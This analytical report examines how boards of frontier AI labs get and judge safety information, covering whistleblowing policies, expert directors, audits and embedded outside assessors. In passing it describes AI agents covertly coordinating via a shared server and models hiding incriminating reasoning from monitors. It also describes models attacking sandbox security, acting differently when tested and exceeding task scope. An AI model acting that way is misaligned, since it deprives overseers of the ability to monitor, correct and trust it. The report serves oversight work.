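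If the developer is OpenAI Group, the act requires the reports to go to the Group's directors, who do not include Kolter and Christiano. The act also does not require anyone to send the reports to Anthropic's trustees.

An employee who sues under the act must first show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then meet a demanding standard, proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This would help Wang, Korbak and Balesni only if they made a report that the act protects. An argument that a model design will make future systems harder to monitor may be too general, and METR is a nonprofit, not a government authority.

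### How the labs' policies compare

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, scored nine AI companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 criteria. The table shows the five highest-scoring companies' results on the criteria most relevant to a board.

| Score out of 10 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
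| Average of all points | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Separate channel for reports about executives or directors | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Anonymous reports with two-way communication | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impartial person or department to receive reports | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Independent, expert and well-resourced investigators | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Right to appeal to an independent body or the board | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
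| Measures of whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alibaba Cloud and Mistral averaged 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero. The three leaders are too close to rank, but their weaknesses differ. OpenAI has a separate route for complaints about executives, which suits an accusation like Sutskever's, but it scored zero for anonymous two-way communication, which would let investigators question someone without learning who they are. Anthropic has the reverse pattern. Directors who need to judge an informant would want both, because an anonymous letter is very hard to check if nobody can question the sender.

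A zero may mean only that the Future of Life Institute found no information. The scores also draw on both published documents and companies' descriptions of themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have public policies, but Google DeepMind does not, so Google's score relies on its answers to the Institute's survey. Meta's relies partly on its answers, and xAI's on answers it gave for the previous edition. The Institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and the dismissals.

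Three companies said in the survey that investigators could consult the company's own AI experts in confidence to understand a technical report. None of the three said that investigators could hire outside experts without managers' approval. Even when a report bypasses the chief executive, investigators may therefore still need his staff to explain it. Meta told the Institute that, under rules it is drafting for AI risks, all reports would ultimately go to an internal governance group and two named officers, but it did not mention the board.

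No company scored any points for tracking measures of how well its system works, such as how long investigations take or how many people report retaliation. A quarter without reports could mean that nothing serious happened or that employees don't trust the channel. Directors could start to tell which by asking for these measures and by surveying staff anonymously about whether they would use the channel.

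## What technical experts on a board can change

Directors who receive an employee's warning still have to decide whether it is right. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had been arguing about how easily people can follow a model's written reasoning, and most lawyers or bankers would struggle to judge whether a decline in that readability was serious or minor. The obvious remedy is to add a director who can. OpenAI now has two machine-learning researchers, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, on its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Directors like them can make a board much less dependent on executives for technical judgment, but they can do far less about its need to get facts from those executives.

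### What expertise adds

A board member who is a professor of machine learning knows what to expect in a model's safety results, so she can notice that a test is missing. A banker reading the same results would see only what was reported. If the model can operate a computer by itself and nobody has checked whether it respects limits on its access, the professor can ask for that test before the launch without being told that anything went wrong.

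An expert director can also see when a result does not support the conclusion that managers draw from it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about the safety of its GPT-6 Astra model, reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's staff worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so they built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. A lay reader would probably have accepted the first score. OpenAI's staff raised the problem themselves, but an expert director could raise it at a company where the staff had not.

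Experts can also better challenge estimates of risk. Suppose managers put the chance of a serious accident at 1 in 1,000 by multiplying three 1 in 10 chances: that the model attempts something harmful, that the monitoring software misses it, and that the sandbox fails to contain it. A lay director can ask whether that risk is acceptable, but an expert would ask whether the three events are independent, since a model clever enough to fool the monitor is probably also better at escaping the sandbox. If the monitor and the sandbox each fail half the time against such a model, the chance of an accident is 1 in 40. These numbers are invented, but estimates of this kind often depend on an assumption of independence that managers leave out of the summary.

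A director with technical expertise can still be unaware of what has happened inside the company. Few boards could have had a better-qualified member than Ilya Sutskever. He wrote to OpenAI's outside directors about a safety review for GPT-4 Turbo, but he did not know whether the model had been through it.

An expert may still find a gap that would let an event go unnoticed. For example, a director who had heard nothing about the agents' message board could have asked in June 2026 whether OpenAI's monitoring software was running during its hacking tests.

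Expertise also doesn't give a director more time or power. A professor on the board still has to find half an hour to read the report on a launch. If she concludes that the launch is unsafe, she has only one vote, and she has to persuade other directors who cannot check her reasoning.

### A model that "passed"

Suppose a board paper reports that a model "passed" its safety tests. A careful lay director and an expert would probably ask different questions.

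| Subject | A lay director asks | An expert asks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | What would have counted as failing, and who decided? | Did anyone change the pass mark after seeing results? |
| Coverage | Which planned tests did staff skip or postpone? | Why is there no test of many copies of the model working together? |
| Sample | How many times did staff run each test? | What rate of failure could that many runs have missed? |
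| Conditions | Did staff test the version we are about to sell? | Were the safeguards on, and how much time and computing power did the model have? |
| Behaviour | Could the model have been on its best behaviour? | How often did its reasoning mention a test, and did it act differently when it did? |
| Disagreement | Did anyone on the staff object, and may I speak to them? | Which result came closest to failing? |

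A director without technical training can expose a bad process by asking about skipped tests and objections, but judging the answers is harder. For example, a banker on the board who hears that staff ran each test 100 times without a failure will probably feel reassured.

A technical expert on the board will be less reassured than other directors by a report of a hundred test runs without a failure. If a model fails at a true rate r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives a rough upper limit on r of about 3/n. A hundred clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 3 per cent, at which a model that performs a million tasks a day could fail 30,000 times a day. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, staff would need about 30,000 clean runs.

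A technical expert on the board would ask how likely the tests were to catch a serious flaw, since a board paper may give only the result. Suppose the directors start by putting the chance of a serious flaw at 20 per cent, and a sound model always passes. If the tests catch nine flawed models in ten, a pass reduces that chance to about 2 per cent. If they catch only three in ten, perhaps because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a pass reduces it to about 15 per cent.

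OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra shows why directors need to read test results alongside one another. In a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from inside the company, Astra received roughly half as many flags as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for more serious misaligned behaviour (broadly, acting against what people intended). The overview also discloses that Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

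A lay director might read these two results as one good and the other separate and slightly worrying. An expert would ask whether the second helps to explain the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor flagged 80 of them, while Astra got 40 flags. If the monitor still catches 80 per cent of misbehaviour, Astra misbehaved 50 times, and OpenAI has halved the problem. But if the monitor now catches only 40 per cent, Astra misbehaved 100 times, as often as Sol, and only the number of flags has fallen.

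OpenAI can fairly reply that its evidence of Astra's ability to evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which staff told the model to try. OpenAI also gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. By OpenAI's account, Sol did so in 56 per cent of these tests and Astra in none. This suggests a real improvement, but an expert on the board would still want to know how many times staff ran the test, whether Astra recognised the traps and what share of bad behaviour the monitor catches for each model.

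### The committee's two formal delays

Kolter, who has chaired the SSC since 2024, gave the best public evidence of what it does when he testified at the Musk trial on 12 May 2026. He said the committee had formally requested two delays and had held up models "many other times" by asking for data before its final review, according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He also said there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority.

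Kolter's testimony shows that the SSC does more than receive briefings. He has an interest in describing his committee as effective, but he was under oath, and his account could be checked against OpenAI's records. The data requests are probably a better sign of technical oversight than the formal delays, because someone has to read the evidence closely to know what is missing, while a board can demand a delay for many reasons, including concern about bad publicity.

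The lack of pushback is harder to interpret, because a committee could truthfully report none whether it had won every argument or avoided the difficult ones. Managers may respect the committee, or they may have agreed that the models weren't ready. The SSC may also have asked only for short delays that did the company little harm, and never for anything that managers strongly opposed.

OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, when, for how long or over what concern. The testimony would fit a delay of two days or two months. OpenAI also hasn't said how many releases the committee reviewed without objecting, or whether any of the extra data changed a decision. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to publish these details and the board resolution that defines the committee's authority, and to say whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

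The committee's experts see the evidence after OpenAI's staff and management do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, management approves or rejects the recommendations, and the SSC oversees those decisions. When OpenAI made the committee independent, The Decoder reported that senior managers would brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases. Kolter therefore reviews a case that other experts have already prepared for executives. This makes his requests for data more important, because without them he would be judging the managers' conclusions on evidence the managers had chosen.

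His research is well suited to part of this job. When OpenAI appointed him, it noted that in 2023 his team had developed automated ways to bypass the safeguards of language models (OpenAI, 2024). Someone with that background would treat some of Astra's results with care. In OpenAI's tests of requests designed to get around its rules on hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, a big improvement on Sol's 59 per cent. But an attacker can try more than once, and if ten attempts each had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, at least one would succeed 59 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent and Astra has other defences, so this calculation is only a rough illustration of why an attacker's persistence matters.

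However, no single expert can cover everything the SSC oversees. Kolter said in an interview carried by Fortune (2025) that its work went well beyond existential dangers to "the entire swath of safety and security issues". A model might help someone build a weapon, or harm the mental health of people who confide in it. A specialist in attacks on language models knows little more about teenage depression than a lay director does. The committee's other members in 2024 were Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency. Nakasone may have had more relevant experience than Kolter on cyber-attacks.

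### Astra and the training pauses

Kolter testified before OpenAI made its hardest decisions of 2026. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and held back its largest training run until 28 August. On 1 September it judged that Astra had reached the critical level and that the safeguards were good enough for release, and it launched the model two days later.

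Any of these would have been an obvious matter for the SSC, but OpenAI doesn't mention the committee in either of its two long posts about Astra's safety. OpenAI was briefing the committee by late July, but it is not publicly known whether the committee proposed a pause, approved the restart or asked for changes to Astra's safeguards.

This silence is only weak evidence that the committee did nothing. Companies rarely describe how their boards reach decisions, and under the framework managers can slow down a model on their own. The committee might also have influenced managers without a formal vote, as it did when it asked for more data. But crediting its experts with the pauses would be a mistake, because managers had strong reasons of their own to stop training after an attack that had become international news.

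The committee also needed its experts more than usual for Astra. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework, last updated in April 2025, set no specific safeguards for models at the critical level. OpenAI had said it would add them before any model reached that level, but it designated Astra as critical without having done so. The directors therefore had no published standard for judging the safeguards. A lay director can check a result against a written standard, but without one, somebody has to judge whether the protection is sufficient, and the company employs the people best able to do so.

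Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's estimate that its new security controls would add 20 per cent on average to the computing needed for parts of its training. Managers have to weigh this expense against competition from other labs. The SSC's members owe their duty to the mission, so an expert among them could usefully ask which controls managers had rejected as too expensive.

OpenAI later decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reported that the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. According to a headline for CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026), OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The committee had a second expert by then, but outsiders cannot tell whether that made any difference because they do not know what he or Kolter recommended.

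### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026, a few days after Astra's release. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed basic work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of the models' answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked for the US government on evaluating advanced models. In its announcement, the OpenAI Foundation called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

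Explaining why he joined OpenAI's board, Christiano wrote that there is now a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* led with the criticism of OpenAI, but Christiano had criticized the whole industry and said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices in particular.

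He argues first that AI systems may soon be able to do AI research without people. Better systems would then do better research, and he thinks six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than all the years since 2017, when researchers introduced the design behind today's language models. He expects research to become fully automated in anywhere from several months to several years. Second, he argues that developers train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide their actions. He considers recent incidents evidence that this worry is more than theoretical.

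If he is right, a safety committee that mainly reviews releases would miss much of the danger, which would arise inside the company from models that do research and may never go on sale. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a model of that kind. An expert director can therefore change what a committee asks to see and improve its understanding of what it gets. A lay director would be unlikely to insist on reviewing internal research models when the agenda is full of products.

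Christiano put the risk at 4 per cent over one year and 15 per cent over three. These figures imply that if the first year passes safely, the risk over the next two is about 11 per cent, or nearly 6 per cent a year, so he expects the danger to grow. He stressed that these are subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model. Even so, a published estimate helps the other directors. If managers put the risk at a tenth of his figure, the committee can ask both sides which step of the estimate they disagree about and what evidence would change their minds.

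Zico Kolter's non-voting observer seat on OpenAI Group's board should let him hear what its directors hear, but not what executives leave out. On the Safety and Security Committee, he has one of five votes if the other four members are still serving.

The Foundation's announcement also states that, as a Senior Technical Advisor, Christiano will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. That is his title at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body where he works. The recusal almost certainly covers only his government job, because applying it to the SSC would leave him practically nothing to do there. He would therefore stay out of government dealings with OpenAI and government tests of any company's models, but would be free to examine OpenAI's models as a director.

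His presence is not evidence that OpenAI is safe, and he doesn't claim it is. He wrote that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, outsiders should look for something the committee changed, but OpenAI would have to publish more for them to find it.

### Accountants, bankers and risk officers

Companies in other industries have had expert directors for decades, and economists have tested whether they help. The evidence is mixed, and it mostly measures benefits to shareholders.

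DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?*, studied 702 appointments of outside directors to audit committees before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took effect. They measured each company's share price change over the three days around the announcement, adjusted for market movements. Prices rose on average when the new director was an accounting expert, but not when the director had broader financial experience, such as running a company. The gain was concentrated among companies that already had relatively strong governance.

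A three-day window makes it less likely that a slow change at the company explains the result. But the study measures what investors expected, and they may also learn other things from an appointment, such as that a respected accountant was willing to join. The most useful lesson for an AI lab is that the skill had to be specific. If the pattern carries over, a director who has designed safety tests would help an SSC more than a successful technology executive would, and she would help most where the committee already had the power to act on her findings.

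In *Financial expertise of directors*, Güner, Malmendier and Tate (2008) followed about 280 large American companies from 1988 to 2001 to see what experts do once on the board. When commercial bankers joined a board, the company borrowed more and its investment depended less on the cash it had on hand. But the money went mainly to companies with good credit and poor opportunities, rather than to companies short of funds for promising projects, where it would have been good for shareholders. Companies with investment bankers on their boards issued more bonds and made worse acquisitions.

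Companies may appoint bankers because they already plan to borrow. To separate the bankers' effect from those plans, the three economists used the drop in banker appointments during an earlier banking crisis, which had little to do with a company's current plans. Their study is therefore the best evidence of the four that experts change decisions. The bankers were evidently influential, but their influence seems to have served the interests of banks. A machine-learning expert whose own company, laboratory or investments gain from faster progress in AI would be in the same position on an AI lab's board.

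*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) studies American banks around the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis, measured by either their accounts or their share prices, which suggests that experts don't necessarily make a board more careful. These banks performed slightly better before the crisis and much worse during it.

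The authors found that powerful chief executives did not explain the result, which counts against the suspicion that reckless chief executives had picked friendly experts to approve what they wanted. They think it more likely that the experts understood the risks and judged them worth taking for shareholders. The finding is correlational, and banks with an appetite for complicated business may simply need directors who understand it. Still, the finding makes it hard to argue that directors who understand a risk will generally want less of it.

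Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) found a more encouraging pattern at similar banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, they scored just over 70 of the largest American bank holding companies on how strong and independent their risk management was. The score depended on factors such as whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered the board's risk committee, including how often it met and whether it had an experienced independent member.

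Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. They also had lower tail risk, measured by how far their shares fell on their worst days of the year. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next. These are correlations, and a cautious bank may both pay its risk officer well and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officer is less responsible for the results. Following the same banks over time reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

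The two bank studies are compatible. The expert directors had a duty to shareholders, who gain from risks that pay off, while a risk officer's job is to limit risk. The officer also works at the bank every day and commands staff, and so has information that a part-time director lacks. This suggests that at an AI lab, an expert's job and sources of information matter at least as much as the expertise. The SSC's members have the advantage of a duty to the mission, but they are part-time outsiders. The nearest equivalent to a strong risk officer would be a senior safety executive whom managers could not easily overrule. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the Hugging Face attack.

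None of these results applies directly to AI labs. Banks make thousands of loans, so their mistakes show up in figures that outsiders can compare, while an AI lab may have few or no disasters before a terrible one. The studies are better evidence of how experts behave on boards than of how much safer an expert would make an AI company.

### Shared assumptions, ties and deference

Experts in a young field have often learned from the same people and use the same methods. If most machine-learning researchers believe that reading a model's written reasoning is a good way to supervise it, adding another researcher to the board will not challenge that belief. Suppose each of two experts would miss a serious flaw 30 per cent of the time. Both will miss it only 9 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but 30 per cent of the time if they always miss the same flaws.

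This objection doesn't fit Christiano well, because his view is much gloomier than the one in OpenAI's public statements. But he and Kolter are both machine-learning researchers, and neither has spent a career investigating accidents. Someone from aviation safety or nuclear power might understand less of a test result but see more significance in on-call staff letting a suspicious test continue. The SSC seems to have nobody like that, a director who is an expert on how organisations fail but a layperson on the models.

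Ties to the lab or its industry are harder to avoid, because people who understand advanced models have usually worked with companies that build or use them. When Kolter was appointed in 2024, he was chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, a start-up in AI safety and security, and chief expert at the engineering company Bosch. Gray Swan could gain or lose from OpenAI's decisions. Christiano spent four years at OpenAI, and the Foundation did not say in its announcement whether he still holds any equity from that time. These facts don't show that either man is biased, and an expert without any ties might know too little to be useful. The evidence on bankers gives a board good reason to manage the problem by disclosing the ties and keeping a director out of decisions that affect his other employer.

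An expert's knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. His government work kept him familiar with newer models. His recusal protects him from a conflict of interest, but if it covers all of the government's model evaluations, he will lose that way of comparing OpenAI's models with those of other companies.

A lab's most important findings may also be unpublished. Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the SSC in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". One of Korbak's tasks was to find out why the reasoning of Astra's family of models had become harder to monitor. An outside professor could understand his explanation in an afternoon, but she would not have known it existed. Expert directors therefore still need to talk regularly with the staff who do the work, and those staff have to feel free to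 talk to them.

Finally, the other directors may stop thinking for themselves once an expert joins. This is sometimes sensible. Suppose a committee of five must decide whether a test result is sound, and its one expert is right 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 60 per cent. If all five vote independently, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time, so they would do better to defer to the expert.

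Deference becomes harmful on questions where the expert has no special skill. How much risk the public should bear for a useful product is partly a moral question, and deciding whether to believe a chief executive's explanation requires judging people. If every committee member, including the expert, is right 60 per cent of the time on such questions, a committee that defers to her is also right 60 per cent of the time, while one whose members vote independently is right 68 per cent of the time. Lay directors who are used to deferring on test results may not notice when a question falls outside the expert's field.

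A second expert helps if the two are willing to disagree in front of the other directors. A banker on the board cannot tell which expert is right about a monitor's catch rate, but he can ask each what the other has overlooked, and he can refuse to approve the launch until someone runs a test that would settle the question.

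## Board staff, written reporting duties and outside assessors

A director who won't approve a launch without another test usually has to ask the company's own staff to run it, and the result comes back through managers who want to launch. Directors can also get information by employing their own staff, relying on internal auditors, requiring managers to report certain things in writing or bringing in outsiders.

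Accounting is a useful model because American law already gives directors a lot of control over how it is checked. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the audit committee of a listed company hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor, who reports to it directly. The committee can also hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense, but these rights cover the accounts and not safety tests.

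The table shows who would make the main decisions if each arrangement were designed to suit the board. Many real versions are weaker.

| | Board staff | Internal audit | Managers' written reports | Outside financial auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions? | Directors | Head of audit, with the board's approval | Whoever writes the rule | Auditor, following public standards |
| Who pays? | Company, from a budget directors control | Company, from a budget the board approves | Company | Company, at a fee the audit committee sets |
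| Who may be interviewed? | Anyone at the company | Anyone at the company | Nobody | Anyone with relevant information |
| Who receives the unedited result? | Directors | Board or its audit committee | Board | Audit committee |
| Who can end it? | Directors | Board | Whoever can amend the rule | Audit committee |

A board can lose most of the benefit by giving up one of these decisions. For example, an assessor who may interview anyone is of limited use if the chief executive edits the findings before directors see them.

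### Staff who work for the directors

Law professors Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon argue in *Board 3.0* (2019) that outside directors of large listed companies know too little, have too few resources and lack strong reasons to find out more. Their model is the private equity firm, which buys companies and puts its own people on their boards, where they can ask the firm's analysts to check what managers tell them. Gilson and Gordon propose that listed companies add some directors of this kind, with support staff, a strategy review committee and pay linked to the long-term share price.

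The support staff are the most useful part of this proposal for an AI lab. An analyst working for the board in the earlier hypothetical could keep the list of safety tests due each quarter and open the record behind "rare logging failures". She would tell the lawyer that the report existed and help the banker interpret it. The proposed pay is less suitable, because a director whose wealth depends on the share price has a reason to want an early launch.

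Staff also give a part-time committee more working time. If five members of a hypothetical committee each work two days a month, they have 120 days a year between them, and two full-time analysts would add about 440. Even a very diligent committee would struggle to read a large lab's test records by itself.

Directors with their own analyst would still depend on someone else's judgment. The analyst can be wrong, and engineers may tell her less if they see her as a spy. But she would not be responsible for launching products, so she would have no need to defend a launch, and the directors could replace her without the chief executive's agreement.

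The October 2025 agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure give the OpenAI Foundation a basis for requesting board staff. They require OpenAI Group to provide the resources and personnel the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and they promise the Foundation access to the company's models and employees. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the Group, although it had hired people for grantmaking and general operations. The Foundation also had no chief executive of its own.

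The Foundation may have oversight staff it has not announced, or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may use the Group's people. Borrowed staff would help with technical questions, but an engineer who expects to return to her old team in six months has a career reason not to embarrass its managers. The promise of "reasonably required" resources is also vague, and the Group would prefer to interpret it narrowly.

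Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to publish figures for the committee's funding, personnel and access to the company's technology, so that outsiders can track them from year to year. It also asks whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyer. Paul Christiano's appointment that September gave the committee another expert, but he is a part-time director too. He could spot a missing test much faster than most directors, but would still need someone to follow it up on the days he was elsewhere.

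### Internal audit

Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work but do not run those controls. In a common model, operating staff manage the risks in their own work, risk and compliance specialists advise and challenge them, and internal auditors examine both groups and report to the board. The head of audit usually also has a manager inside the company, so the board needs control over the audit head's appointment, pay and dismissal.

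In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argues that internal auditors could find ineffective risk practices, give the board a more accurate picture of current risks and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He acknowledges that audits slow people down, that senior managers may capture the auditors, and that the arrangement depends on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practices.

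The Hugging Face attack suggests how such a team might help. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to agents using a shared server as a message board, and let the test continue. An internal auditor would probably not have been there that day, but she might later have sampled the alerts that staff had closed. If she re-examined one in ten, she would have a 34 per cent chance of seeing at least one of four alerts about the same problem (1 − 0.9⁴). She could do much better by reading every closed alert that involved a possible escape.

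The auditor would also have to recognise the significance of what she was reading, which the on-call staff had not done even though they knew the systems well. If she were trained mainly in accounting, she could establish that someone had closed the alert without asking a senior colleague, but she would need a safety researcher's help to see that the decision was wrong.

### Duties to report in writing

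Directors can get information without asking the right question if a rule requires managers to send them a particular document. In the disclosure model, executives could hide bad results because the board could not tell whether a result existed. A report due on a fixed date removes part of that doubt. If it does not arrive, the directors know to ask for it, and an executive who leaves out something the rule covers breaks the rule.

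Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly capable models, has included written reporting duties. Under the version in force in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company's safeguards were good enough to proceed with a model. Before proceeding, they had to share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with the underlying report on the model's abilities and the internal and external feedback on it.

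The 2025 rule on breaches was narrower. It required the officer to update the board regularly on substantial breaches of the policy and on overall trends, but it did not mention the trustees. The trustees were entitled to the papers behind a major decision, but they might learn of a breach only if a director told them.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around plans for improving safety and Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models. These regular reports can cover models that the company uses internally and never sells, which a report written for a launch would miss. But managers still write them, so trustees depend on managers to include the right evidence, and on somebody to tell them whether the conclusions follow.

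The trustees have few ways to obtain the evidence themselves. Delaware's inspection right does not cover them. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would receive notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business, but a failed safety test is not such an action. The directors the trustees elect do have the inspection right and could look for evidence on their behalf, but may need the company's agreement before sharing confidential papers. Anthropic could solve much of this with a short clause giving the trustees the same documents as the board, at the same time.

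### From finished models to embedded assessors

AI companies have paid for or allowed outside tests of their models for years, usually shortly before release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had given outside testers, including METR and Apollo Research, early versions of its o3 model and launch candidates. It reported their findings in its own safety documents "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI decided what was relevant.

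A test just before launch also comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so testing a finished model could not have caught it. Some of the worst risks may come from models a company uses internally. Others depend less on the model than on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring software covers every use.

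Embedding an assessor inside the lab in principle deals with most of these problems. OpenAI tried a version of this from 21 July to 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its monitoring system, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and found several new vulnerabilities. The public received a broad summary of the 61-page report that went to OpenAI. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose what it had redacted.

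Those terms gave OpenAI a chance to fix the flaws before hackers read about them, which is a sensible reason to keep details private. But an outside reader, or a director who saw only the summary, could not tell whether a gap was a redaction or a subject the evaluators had never examined. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified this.

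Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had very little time for their separate review of the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site and eventually had six. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Independent assessors can therefore come to depend on AI agents for judgment, much as boards depend on executives.

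In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Later that month, OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to study and seven principles for their work, one of which was that the company should have time to fix problems before publication. Constantin (2026) reported the list in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Publishing the list in advance helped assessors prepare, but it also meant that OpenAI took the first step in choosing the questions.

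### The four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four research organisations that study AI models: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR and Transluce are nonprofits. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Who will read the findings |
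|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people on site for four months, with selected models, training data and staff | The public, in two reports that OpenAI may redact |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Researchers working at OpenAI with its internal models | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |
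| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model and records of its behaviour and monitoring | The public, after redactions |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site, with a handful of models and selected tests | The public, after redactions, and the SSC |

OpenAI wrote that assessors would get some of the same internal resources as its researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that this access lets assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". That is plausible, since METR, for example, will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and can set its own priorities within the run it is studying.

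But OpenAI and the assessors agreed the scope of each project before it started, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's is smaller than the one METR had proposed. METR wanted a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, with Hugging Face as its example. A second METR project, on monitoring, is meant to be broader, but OpenAI and METR had not settled its terms.

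According to the same commentary, the four projects leave an important gap because nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. All four assessors will study models and the tools for testing or monitoring them. A director would also want to know whether staff applied the rules on pausing a suspicious test, or whether managers overruled a safety team to meet a launch date. Internal auditors ordinarily answer such questions, which bear more directly on what executives have told the board than studies of models do.

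Goodfire's project is the least like an audit. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for the work, and thezvi thinks it resembles a contract to help the company. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's researchers may well make OpenAI's models safer, but they are in a weaker position to tell directors that OpenAI's managers have made a mistake, because they work for those managers' teams.

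### Choosing whom assessors may interview

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's team may speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names. An assessor who finds a strange result in a test record may therefore first have to check whether the engineer who ran the test is authorised to discuss it. If an employee who isn't authorised approaches the assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

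Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She probably meant Apollo and Transluce, since OpenAI's descriptions of both projects mention researchers who can provide context. She values interviews because employees point out what assessors are missing. She also complained that none of the four can read OpenAI employees' Slack messages to one another.

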